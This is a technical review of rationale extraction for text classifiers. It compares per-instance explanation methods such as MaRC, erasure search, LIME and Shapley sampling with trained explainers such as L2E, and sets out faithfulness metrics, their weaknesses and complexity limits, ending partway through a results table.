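# Explaining text classifiers: trained rationale extractors compared with optimising each explanation separately

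## Rationales for text classifiers and how they are scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, for example by labelling film reviews as positive or negative, or by flagging hate speech. Many classifiers are neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google researchers pretrained on a large body of text. Others then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on labelled examples. Such a network has far too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why it labelled a particular review positive. One common kind of explanation therefore marks the words on which the decision rests. Some methods find those words by running a new optimisation or search for every text. Others train a model once, then use it to mark those words in any new text in a single pass.

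An invented review of twenty words will serve as the example:

> The plot is thin and the ending drags, but the acting is superb and I laughed from start to finish.

A classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of longer words (here one token per word, ignoring punctuation). It then computes a probability for each class from the tokens, say 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. A rationale is the part of the text marked as the basis for the classifier's decision, for instance "acting is superb" and "laughed".

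A mask expresses the same thing in numbers, one per word, from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). Values in between have a meaning too. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, compute the masked input as

masked input = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

where x is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network, λ is the mask value for that word, and b represents an uninformative filler. Their filler is the padding token, which brings short texts up to a common length and which the network learns to ignore during training. At λ = 0.5 the network receives a point halfway between "superb" and padding. Fractional values let an optimiser adjust the mask in small steps. To turn the finished mask into a rationale, researchers usually keep the top few per cent of words by score.

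### Explainer and classifier: two separate choices

Explanation methods involve two choices, whether to train an explainer and whether to change the classifier. A per-instance method runs a new optimisation, search or sampling procedure for every text. A trained explainer, also called an amortised explainer, learns from many texts and then needs one pass for each new one. Post hoc methods of either kind explain a finished classifier without changing it. All four combinations exist, but the two choices are easy to confuse because some of the best-known trained extractors also train the classifier.

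MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß, keeps the classifier fixed and optimises a new mask for each text. L2E, by Situ and colleagues (2021), also keeps the classifier fixed but trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower explanation method. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) train a word selector and a classifier together, and the classifier receives only the selected words.

The remaining combination is to change the classifier and also search separately for each text's rationale. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) do this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They train a classifier on ordinary texts plus copies with most of the words removed at random. They then look for each text's rationale with Parallel Local Search, which makes small changes to the set of kept words and accepts those that improve the score.

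A classifier's accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, can change only if the classifier itself changes. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *UNIREX* that post hoc extraction cannot affect performance on the task, because it begins after the classifier's training has ended. Training L2E's explainer, for example, does not change the classifier's predictions. Hase and colleagues trained no explainer, but they did alter their classifiers, which lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets.

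### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often merged. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the explanation agrees with the words people would mark.

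Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing reasons for any decision, even if nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. If a classifier has learned from its training data that reviews containing "start to finish" are mostly positive, and labels the example review positive on that basis, then the rationale "start to finish" is faithful, but most readers would think it irrelevant. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives a similar pair of explanations for a positive film review. One highlights the words a person would expect and the other highlights irrelevant words, but both may be faithful to their classifiers.

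Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights describe nothing the classifier did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a program's forecast of reoffending. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than as yes or no.

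### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a neural network's decisions, so tests of faithfulness use a proxy: remove words and watch the probability. The usual pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with human rationales. Write p(x) for the probability of the class on the full text x, p(r) for its probability on the rationale alone, and p(x∖r) for its probability on the text without the rationale. Then

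sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that the classifier's probability barely falls when it sees only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability falls a lot when the rationale is removed. Suppose the classifier gives the example review a probability of 0.90 in full, 0.85 with only "acting is superb" and "laughed", and 0.30 without those four words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With a starting probability of 0.90, both scores must lie between −0.10 and 0.90. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier is more confident on the rationale than on the whole review, which can easily happen here because the rationale leaves out the remark about the thin plot.

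The two scores detect different faults. If the rationale were only "superb", the classifier might still give a probability of 0.85 from it, so sufficiency would stay at 0.05. But the rest of the text would still contain "laughed", which might keep the probability at 0.80, so comprehensiveness would be only 0.10.

Both scores depend on how many words the rationale contains. A rationale that covers the entire review has a sufficiency of exactly zero and explains nothing. Researchers therefore often rank the words by score and average over several lengths. In the MaRC experiments Brinner and Zarrieß use nineteen, from the top 5% to the top 95% of words:

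average sufficiency = (1/19) · Σ [p(x) − p(rᵢ)], for i = 1 to 19

average comprehensiveness = (1/19) · Σ [p(x) − p(x∖rᵢ)], for i = 1 to 19

Here rᵢ contains the top 5·i per cent of words. For the twenty-word review, r₁ contains the highest-scoring word, r₂ the top two, and so on up to r₁₉, which contains the top nineteen. An explanation gets a good average sufficiency only if the classifier recovers its confidence from very few words, so the measure favours isolated strong words over whole phrases.

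Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. DeYoung and colleagues average scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They use the probability of the class the classifier predicted, whereas Brinner and Zarrieß use that of the correct class, and these classes differ whenever the classifier is wrong. Some authors also reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

### Measuring agreement with people

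Suppose an annotator marks "the acting is superb" and "I laughed from start to finish" in the example review, ten words in all. The rationale "acting is superb" plus "laughed" has four words, all among the ten. Its precision, the share of its words that the annotator also marked, is 4/4 = 1.0. Its recall, the share of the annotator's words that it includes, is 4/10 = 0.4. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 · 1.0 · 0.4 / (1.0 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57.

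Token F1 requires a definite set of words, so methods that give every word a score need a cut-off before it can be used. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered from the highest-scoring word. The maximum area is 1, which a method reaches by ranking every word that people marked above every unmarked one. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that people marked, so a value of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

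Unlike those two measures, span overlap takes account of whether the words form phrases. The intersection over union (IoU) of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words they cover together. "Acting is superb" and "the acting is superb" share three words out of four, so their IoU is 0.75. "Laughed" and "I laughed from start to finish" have an IoU of 1/6. ERASER counts a predicted span as a match if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and computes an F1 score from the matches. In the example, one of the two predicted spans matches and one of the two human spans is found, so the IoU F1 is 0.5.

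Later work has kept these names but changed the definitions. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, drop the 0.5 threshold and average each span's best overlap, which would give the example a score of about 0.46. They also average token F1 and IoU F1 over the nineteen cut-offs. Scores from the earlier and later experiments therefore should not be ranked together. On film reviews, MaRC has a token F1 of 0.473 in the earlier experiments, which predicted a suitable rationale length, and 0.404 in the later ones.

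### The film reviews with human rationales

Much of the evidence on rationales comes from one set of 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, all written before 2002. Half are positive and half negative, and the set includes only reviews with a clearly high or low rating. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) added human rationales by asking annotators to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film. Annotators did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, highlighting between eight and nine passages per review on average.

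People varied a good deal in how much they marked. In a comparison of four annotators, the least thorough highlighted about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. They agreed better on where the evidence was. Of the least thorough annotator's passages, 91% overlapped with a passage marked by at least one other person, compared with 76% of the most thorough annotator's. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, collected marks from six more people on 100 reviews each and found it useful to model each annotator's style separately.

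Incomplete marks make scoring unreliable, because an explainer loses precision for finding evidence that the annotator skipped. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired annotators to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews. The fuller annotations cover 31.4% of the words on average, compared with 7.2% for the originals. However, a model that Brinner and Zarrieß trained directly on the original human marks reached an IoU F1 of only 0.144 on the fuller test marks, behind MaRC at 0.181, which used no human marks. They attribute similar results to the mismatch between training and test annotations.

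ERASER's results on these reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a network computes internally to combine the words in its input, with LIME, a per-instance method that repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Attention agreed better with the human marks, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129.

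### Deleted words and unnatural inputs

Without its rationale, the example review reads "The plot is thin and the ending drags, but the and I from start to finish." The classifier was trained on nothing like this, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may come from the loss of evidence or from the classifier's erratic response to broken text. Zaidan and colleagues warned in 2007 that deletion leaves ungrammatical sentences, and suggested replacing each deleted word with a special mask token.

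Using a mask token does not remove the difficulty. Hase and colleagues describe a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word turns every input into the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The classifier's answer then depends largely on its random starting values and training settings, and so does any explanation computed from it. The same problem occurs in a milder form with full-length reviews. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested the extreme case by masking every word. This leaves only the length of the text, so a classifier should do about as well as always guessing the most common class, but ordinarily trained classifiers did worse.

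When Hase and colleagues included masked texts in the training data, comprehensiveness fell for the same search procedure, by as much as 24 points on one dataset. They conclude that the scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, where a classifier's confidence is easier to push to either extreme.

Someone can also exploit the weakness on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, a rationale alone or a review without its rationale. The program sends full reviews to the original classifier. It outputs a probability of 1 for the class when given only the rationale, and 0 when given the review without it. The comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations and the F1 score for classification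 stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Nobody would deploy such a wrapper, but joint training can also change how a classifier responds to fragments, whereas a post hoc explainer leaves the classifier fixed. UNIREX includes both faithfulness scores in the classifier's training objective, so a better score for UNIREX may come partly from the classifier learning to treat fragments differently.

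Madsen and colleagues reduce the problem by masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of the training examples. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, and masked inputs were mostly no longer out of distribution for the classifier, according to statistical tests. Because the masking has to be done during fine-tuning, a classifier already in use would have to be retrained, and the trustworthy scores would apply to the retrained model, not the original.

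## Optimising or searching for an explanation of one text

A per-instance method can optimise a mask, search through sets of words, or average the effects of many random deletions. In each case it runs the classifier on altered copies of the text, often hundreds or thousands of times.

### MaRC: adjusting a mask step by step

MaRC, the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, finds its mask by gradient descent. At each step it computes how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in the mask, then moves the mask slightly in the direction that improves the explanation. The masked input is the blend of word and padding defined earlier, λ · x + (1 − λ) · b. MaRC also computes a complement, in which the kept and removed parts change places:

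complement = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

If λ is 0.9 for "superb", the masked input contains 90% of the word's representation and the complement contains 10%. The optimiser minimises

loss = −log p(masked input) + log p(complement) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where p is the probability of the class to explain. The first term falls as the probability on the kept text rises, and the second falls as the probability on the complement drops. Fong and Vedaldi had pursued these two aims separately, on images, in 2017. The term Ω_λ penalises long rationales:

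Ω_λ = α_λ · (average of all λ)²

with α_λ = 1 in the film-review experiments.

The probabilities assumed earlier for the example review show how these terms interact. Keeping "acting is superb" and "laughed" gave a probability of 0.85 on the kept words and 0.30 on the rest. Four words out of twenty make the average λ 0.2, so the loss without Ω_σ is 0.16 − 1.20 + 0.04 = −1.00. Keeping only "superb" gave 0.85 and 0.80, for a loss of about 0.16 − 0.22 + 0.00 = −0.06. The longer rationale has a much lower loss because of the complement term. Without that term, the single word would have the lower loss, at 0.17 against 0.20.

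Nothing so far stops the mask from picking out scattered words. MaRC therefore does not adjust the mask values directly. It gives each word i a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and lets the weight spread to nearby words:

influence of word i on word j = w_i · exp(−(i − j)² / σ_i)

λ_j = sigmoid(sum of the influences of all words on word j)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a width of 2, a word's immediate neighbour receives 61% of its weight and a word two places away receives 14%. With a width of 10 the figures are 90% and 67%, and with a width of 0.2 even the neighbour receives less than 1%. The last term of the loss rewards large widths:

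Ω_σ = −α_σ · (average of log σ_i)

with α_σ = 1.2. Because of the logarithm, each further increase in width earns less, so a width can stay small where the classifier's response favours a sharp boundary. Brinner and Zarrieß want whole phrases because "good" means something different after "not". Even where there is no "not", they argue, a reader needs the neighbouring words to see that.

MaRC optimises with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent with momentum, which Brinner and Zarrieß found essential for avoiding poor local solutions. All weights start at 1.2 and all widths at 2, which puts most mask values at about 0.95, so MaRC begins with nearly the whole text and then removes words. At every step it adds random noise (standard deviation 0.03) to the masked input and the complement, and sets a random 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1. The noise makes it harder for the optimiser to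 exploit the classifier's erratic response to one exact combination of mask values.

### MaRC's results on film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on the film reviews with the fuller human annotations, using a BERT classifier with 96.5% accuracy. The table shows MaRC's scores and the effect of leaving out each component.

| Version of MaRC | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
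|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Without noise | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |
| Without the sparsity term Ω_λ | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| Without the width term Ω_σ | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Without the complement | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

Leaving out the sparsity term does the most damage, probably because the optimiser then has little reason to remove anything and the ranking of the words means less. Leaving out the complement lowers comprehensiveness by 0.214, as expected from the worked example. The width term raises IoU F1, which measures agreement with human annotators on whole phrases, from 0.091 to 0.163, but slightly lowers comprehensiveness.

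Among the post hoc methods compared, MaRC agreed best with people. The next best scores were 0.436 for token F1 and 0.125 for IoU F1. Brinner and Zarrieß chose MaRC's settings by judging how coherent its explanations looked on other reviews, which may have helped it here, but they also set up some of the competing methods to favour longer spans.

Shapley sampling clearly scored best on faithfulness, with a comprehensiveness of 0.728. It adds the words in random orders and averages the change in probability that each word causes. According to the paper, only Shapley sampling beat MaRC on these scores, but in its reported results two other methods were also narrowly ahead of MaRC on one score each. Occlusion, which deletes short spans one at a time, was ahead on sufficiency (0.022), and a version of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from padding to the real text, was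 ahead on comprehensiveness (0.528).

Brinner and Zarrieß find the success of Shapley sampling unsurprising, since it adds words and records the change in output, which is close to what the scores measure. It also used much more computation than LIME, with 25 random orders per text, or about 12,500 runs of the classifier for 500 words, compared with 50 runs for LIME.

### Searching for words that suffice

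A search keeps or removes whole words. The simplest form of erasure deletes one word at a time and records the fall in probability. It fails when the evidence is redundant. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves two others to support the same decision. One remedy is to look for the smallest group of words whose deletion changes the decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, object that these groups can be odd and hard to interpret, and that the result still depends on the words left in place. They look instead for sufficient input subsets, which are small groups of words that lead to the same decision on their own.

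The user sets a threshold for the decision, say a probability of 0.7. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the full text, try masking each remaining word in turn. Permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the probability highest, and repeat until no words remain.
2. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold. These words form one sufficient subset.
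3. Mask that subset and repeat the procedure on the other words, until they can no longer reach the threshold together.

On the example review, this might produce "superb" as one subset and "laughed" as another, which shows the redundancy. The algorithm masks every word before building up a subset because the probability can dip below the threshold and recover later. Carter and colleagues prefer to work backwards rather than add the most helpful word each time, because some words matter only in combination. For example, neither word in "not bad" is evidence of a positive review on its own.

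For a text of n words, the first pass runs the classifier n(n + 1)/2 times, which is 210 times for 20 words and 125,250 times for 500, though a computer can process many of these runs in parallel. The method guarantees that removing any single word from a subset takes the probability below the threshold, but a smaller subset of quite different words may also reach the threshold.

Carter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts the aroma rating in beer reviews. When they used the same number of top-ranked words from LIME or Integrated Gradients, the probability often fell well short of the threshold. They also fed the network only the sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma. These sentences often did not preserve the prediction, so the network was relying on other parts of the review. When the marked sentences did preserve it, the sufficient subsets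 tended to lie inside them (correlation 0.49).

Sufficiency also depends on what replaces the missing words. Carter and colleagues used an average word representation. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, later applied the algorithm to a BERT classifier for film reviews and tested the resulting subsets by replacing the other words with mask tokens. The subsets contained 22.6% of the words on average, and 97.9% of the subsets preserved the decision. The paper compared the algorithm with Anchors, which searches for a few words that keep the decision stable while the others vary at random. The Anchors subsets contained 1.1% of the words. They preserved the decision in 89.1% of cases when random words filled the gaps, but in 39.6% when mask tokens did.

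### Searching for the best score

If sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure the quality of an explanation, a program can search for the words that optimise them. The number of possible selections grows quickly with the length of the text. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 words out of 20, but about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 out of 200.

Hase and colleagues usually allowed each method 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation. Their Parallel Local Search divides these passes among ten searches, each of which starts from a random set of words and improves it by small changes. They ran it separately for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and for each rationale length, so the best 5% of words may not all be among the best 10%.

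They also included random search, which draws sets of the right size at random and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points on a scale where a probability of 1 is 100 points, but LIME did better in most of the comparisons on comprehensiveness. Only Parallel Local Search beat random search consistently, by as much as 17 points of comprehensiveness. A gradient-guided search, related to MaRC but restricted to whole words, did worse than random search on all five datasets in the main results. MaRC did not exist yet, so we can't tell from this experiment how it would have done with the same budget.

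Zhou and Shah instead search for a complete ranking of the words, maximising comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible rationale length. Twenty words can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but a beam search is possible because the average is a sum with one term for each length, and each term depends only on which words are at the top of the ranking. The search tries every word in first place and keeps the 100 best beginnings. It then extends each one with every unused word and again keeps the best 100, repeating this step until it has ranked the whole text.

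On short film-review sentences, averaging 19 words, the beam search scored 0.740 for comprehensiveness and 0.020 for sufficiency. LIME, the best of the other methods, scored 0.682 and 0.033. Even with a beam of one, which keeps only the best beginning at each step, the search beat LIME on the combined score, 0.697 to 0.649.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

None of these searches guarantees the smallest possible rationale, and complexity theory suggests that no practical algorithm can do so for neural networks in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied a strict version of the problem, which asks whether, for a given classifier, input and number k, some set of at most k input features fixes the decision whatever values the other features take.

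For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, they proved the problem complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers believe this class is harder than NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is hard both because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the length of the input and because confirming a single candidate means checking that no combination of values for the other features would change the decision. It is easy for a single perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A program can rank the features by how much they contribute to the decision and take them from the top until the rest can no longer overturn it.

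The difficulty therefore comes from features that interact, as "not" and "bad" do. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that a small amount of interaction is enough to cause it. The paper studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several small networks. If each network receives one feature, the number of checks needed to find a smallest explanation grows only in proportion to the number of features. If each receives a small fixed number of features, the problem can be as hard as for neural networks in general.

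Text explainers usually solve an easier problem by replacing the missing words with a fixed filler, so checking a candidate takes one run of the classifier. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a smallest set is still NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. They also showed that, for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a set guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the number of features. Marking the entire text gives a set at most n times larger than the smallest, so an efficient algorithm could guarantee hardly anything better.

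Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relaxed the requirement in another way, asking only that the decision hold with a given probability when the other features vary at random. Sampling can estimate that probability well in practice, but choosing among the subsets remains hard, and they proved a similar limit on approximation. The limit holds unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt this. The opposite search, for the smallest set of features whose alteration changes a neural network's decision, is also NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

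These proofs concern the worst case. A search may well find a smallest rationale for an ordinary review, but the user usually has no proof that it did. Hase and colleagues could check every possible set only for short sequences, typically ten tokens or fewer.

### Fitting and averaging instead of searching

LIME, Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP avoid the search for a best set. They estimate a score for every word from the classifier's response to many altered texts. The model that LIME fits to those responses is linear:

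p ≈ β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β_n s_n

Here s_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and β_i is the word's score. A linear model cannot express that "superb" matters less when "laughed" is also present, so the score for "superb" is a compromise between its effect with "laughed" and its effect without it.

The Shapley value, from game theory, defines that compromise exactly. Suppose the example review has a probability of 0.90 with both words, 0.80 with either one and 0.30 with neither, while the other words stay in place. Deleting either word alone lowers the probability by only 0.10. But if a program starts with neither word and adds them one at a time, the first adds 0.50 and the second adds 0.10. Averaging over both orders gives each word a Shapley value of 0.30, and the two values sum to the 0.60 difference between having both words and having neither.

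For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ_S [p(S with word i) − p(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For twenty words there are 524,288 such sets for each word. Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that efficient approximations exist in some cases, unlike for the smallest sufficient set. Shapley sampling averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them.

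KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, estimates the same values by linear regression. It draws random masks, runs the classifier on each, and fits scores for all the words at once, requiring them to add up to the difference between the probability for the full text and for an empty one. To make the regression yield Shapley values, it draws masks that keep k of the n words with a probability proportional to (n − 1) / (k(n − k)). For twenty words, it is therefore more than five times as likely to draw a mask that keeps one word as one that keeps ten.

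### How much the scores depend on chance

KernelSHAP uses random masks, so two runs on the same text can produce different explanations. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained a BERT classifier's decisions on 500 Yelp reviews using five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They compared the word rankings from each pair of runs by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

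| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by the two top fives |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 |

With 200 masks, a common setting, two runs of KernelSHAP shared on average only about one of their five highest-scoring words. A user who ran the program once could not notice this. Shapley sampling was more stable, but using 25 orders on a 100-word review takes about 2,500 runs of the classifier. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, KernelSHAP's correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.24 with 200 masks and 0.76 with 8,000.

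Yang and colleagues found that rankings became less stable as texts grew longer, with a marked decline by 20 tokens. They suggest that a single word or short phrase can strongly affect the label, and that a longer text has so many phrases that a random sample misses many of the combinations that matter. They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between scores. With 25 masks, that difference was close to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated, which can happen when most scores are very small.

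The beam search and the search for sufficient subsets make no random choices, so they give the same explanation every time, though that explanation can still be wrong. MaRC and Parallel Local Search use random numbers, and Brinner and Zarrieß report a single value for each of MaRC's scores, without the variation between runs.

### Choosing a method and a length for each text

No scoring method is best for every text, so Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, select a rationale separately for each one. They compute word scores with six methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. They then form candidate rationales of every length up to a limit, both as separate words and as one continuous span. Finally, they delete each candidate from the text and choose the one whose deletion changes the classifier's output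 most.

Searching a small set of combinations of method, length and type for each text improved comprehensiveness on all four datasets. On MultiRC, a reading test, comprehensiveness rose from 0.47 with the best fixed combination to 0.69. When only the length varied, the average rationale length on MultiRC also fell from 20% of the text to 15%.

Sufficiency, which Chrysostomou and Aletras reverse and rescale so that higher is better, fell from 0.71 to 0.60 on film-review sentences and from 0.85 to 0.49 on medical abstracts. They attribute such losses partly to the shorter rationales. The improvement in comprehensiveness was to be expected, because choosing the candidate whose deletion changes the output most is almost the same as choosing the one with the highest comprehensiveness. Sufficiency played no part in the choice, so its fall is more informative. It suggests that optimising one of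 the two scores does not automatically produce a better explanation.

### Optimised scores as evidence of faithfulness

Researchers have not settled whether a high score is still evidence of faithfulness when a program has searched for it directly. Zhou and Shah argue that researchers who accept these scores as measures of quality have no good reason to prefer an explainer that optimises something else and scores lower. To see whether the beam search had merely exploited the formula, they evaluated it on four other measures. It needed to delete the smallest share of words to change the decision, 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME, and was competitive on two of the others. A random ranking came first on the fourth measure, which they judged to be flawed.

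They also shuffled the rankings slightly. If the high scores had come from unusual reactions to particular fragments, a small change in the order should have lowered them sharply. The scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but remained the best on the measures the search had targeted.

The results of Hase and colleagues give more reason for caution. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the words chosen by Parallel Local Search had a sufficiency of about −21 points. These words pushed the probability far above that on the full text, so the search had not reproduced the original decision. This may be partly because it left out evidence for other classes. The figure was almost the same for classifiers trained on masked texts, so unfamiliar inputs alone do not explain it. A successful search shows how the classifier responds to the chosen words in isolation, but when evidence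 is redundant, it can leave out words that contributed to the decision on the full text.

A more direct test requires a classifier whose basis for decisions is known. Zhou and Shah built such classifiers by assigning random labels to film-review sentences and then inserting text that gave the label away, such as "A total waste of time." The original words no longer carried any information about the label, so an accurate classifier had to use the insertion. When they inserted single words, the beam search, LIME and occlusion found them every time. When they inserted whole sentences into the examples of one class only, 92% of the beam search's top words were correct, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had inserted sentences, the beam search's figure was 67%, below the 72% for LIME and occlusion.

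Zhou and Shah explain the difference by what deletion does in each case. If only one class has inserted sentences, deleting the insertion produces a normal example of the other class. If both classes have them, deletion produces a text with no clue, which resembles neither class. The search therefore did best where deleting words matched how the classifier told the classes apart, and nobody knows in advance whether this is true of a classifier trained on ordinary reviews.

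## Training an explainer for a classifier that stays fixed

Per-instance methods optimise each explanation from scratch, even though explanations of different texts have much in common. If "superb" supports a positive decision in one review, it probably does in others too. A trained explainer can learn such patterns and apply them to new texts.

Researchers can train an explainer in two ways without changing the classifier. They can run a slow explainer, the teacher, on thousands of texts and train a network, the student, to reproduce its output. Or they can train the explainer directly on the goal, without a teacher, for example to choose a small number of words from which the classifier's decision can still be recovered.

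### L2E: learning from a teacher's scores

Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Explain*, call their method L2E. It has two stages:

1. For every training text, run the classifier to get its predicted label and the teacher to get a score for each word. Store the text, the label and the scores.
2. Start with a network whose weights are random. Repeatedly pick a stored example, let the network predict the explanation from the text and the label, and adjust its weights to bring the prediction closer to the teacher's.

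Any method that scores words, including MaRC, can be the teacher. Human labels are unnecessary because the stored label is the classifier's own prediction.

The student could learn to predict the exact scores, but these can change with a teacher's random settings, and highlighted words without numbers are enough for a human reader. Situ and colleagues therefore train it on coarser targets. In the ranking version, the student only has to put the words in the teacher's order:

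loss = −Σ log [exp(v_k) / (exp(v_i) + exp(v_j))], summed over all pairs of words i and j

Here v is the student's score and k is whichever of the two words has the teacher score with the larger absolute value. Suppose the teacher ranks "superb" above "laughed". The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the student scores them 2 and 1, and 1.31 if it scores them 1 and 2. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs and one of 500 words has 124,750, so Situ and colleagues recommend this version for short texts.

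The labelling version sorts the words into five groups: high positive, low positive, neutral, low negative and high negative. The average of the teacher's positive scores separates high from low positive, and the average of the negative scores does the same on the other side. Suppose the teacher scores "superb" 0.30, "laughed" 0.20, "acting" 0.04, "drags" −0.06 and "thin" −0.10. The positive average is 0.18, so "superb" and "laughed" are high positive and "acting" is low positive. The negative average is −0.08, so "thin" is high negative and "drags" is low negative. The student outputs a probability for each group, and the loss is

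loss = −Σ log P(the teacher's group for word i), summed over all words i

Both versions add the predicted label to the start and end of the text before passing it to the student. The student needs the label to score words such as "thin", which counts against a positive decision but in favour of a negative one. The label is also the only information the student has about how the classifier handled a new text, so if the classifier reaches the usual label for an unusual reason, the student cannot detect this.

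### Students compared with their teachers

Situ and colleagues tried six teachers. Besides LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, they used three that work backwards through the classifier: gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The tasks were to classify news items by topic, film-review sentences by sentiment and short sentences by grammatical acceptability. Each student was a transformer, like BERT, but with only four layers.

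Faithfulness was measured as the fall in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), when the words that an explanation marked as important were masked, where p is the probability of the predicted class. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the log-odds fall by 3.04. The table gives the average fall on 100 news items, and higher is better.

| Teacher | Labelling version: teacher | Labelling version: student | Ranking version: teacher | Ranking version: student |
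|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.69 | 6.82 | 3.03 | 1.78 |
| Gradient | 2.69 | 6.59 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
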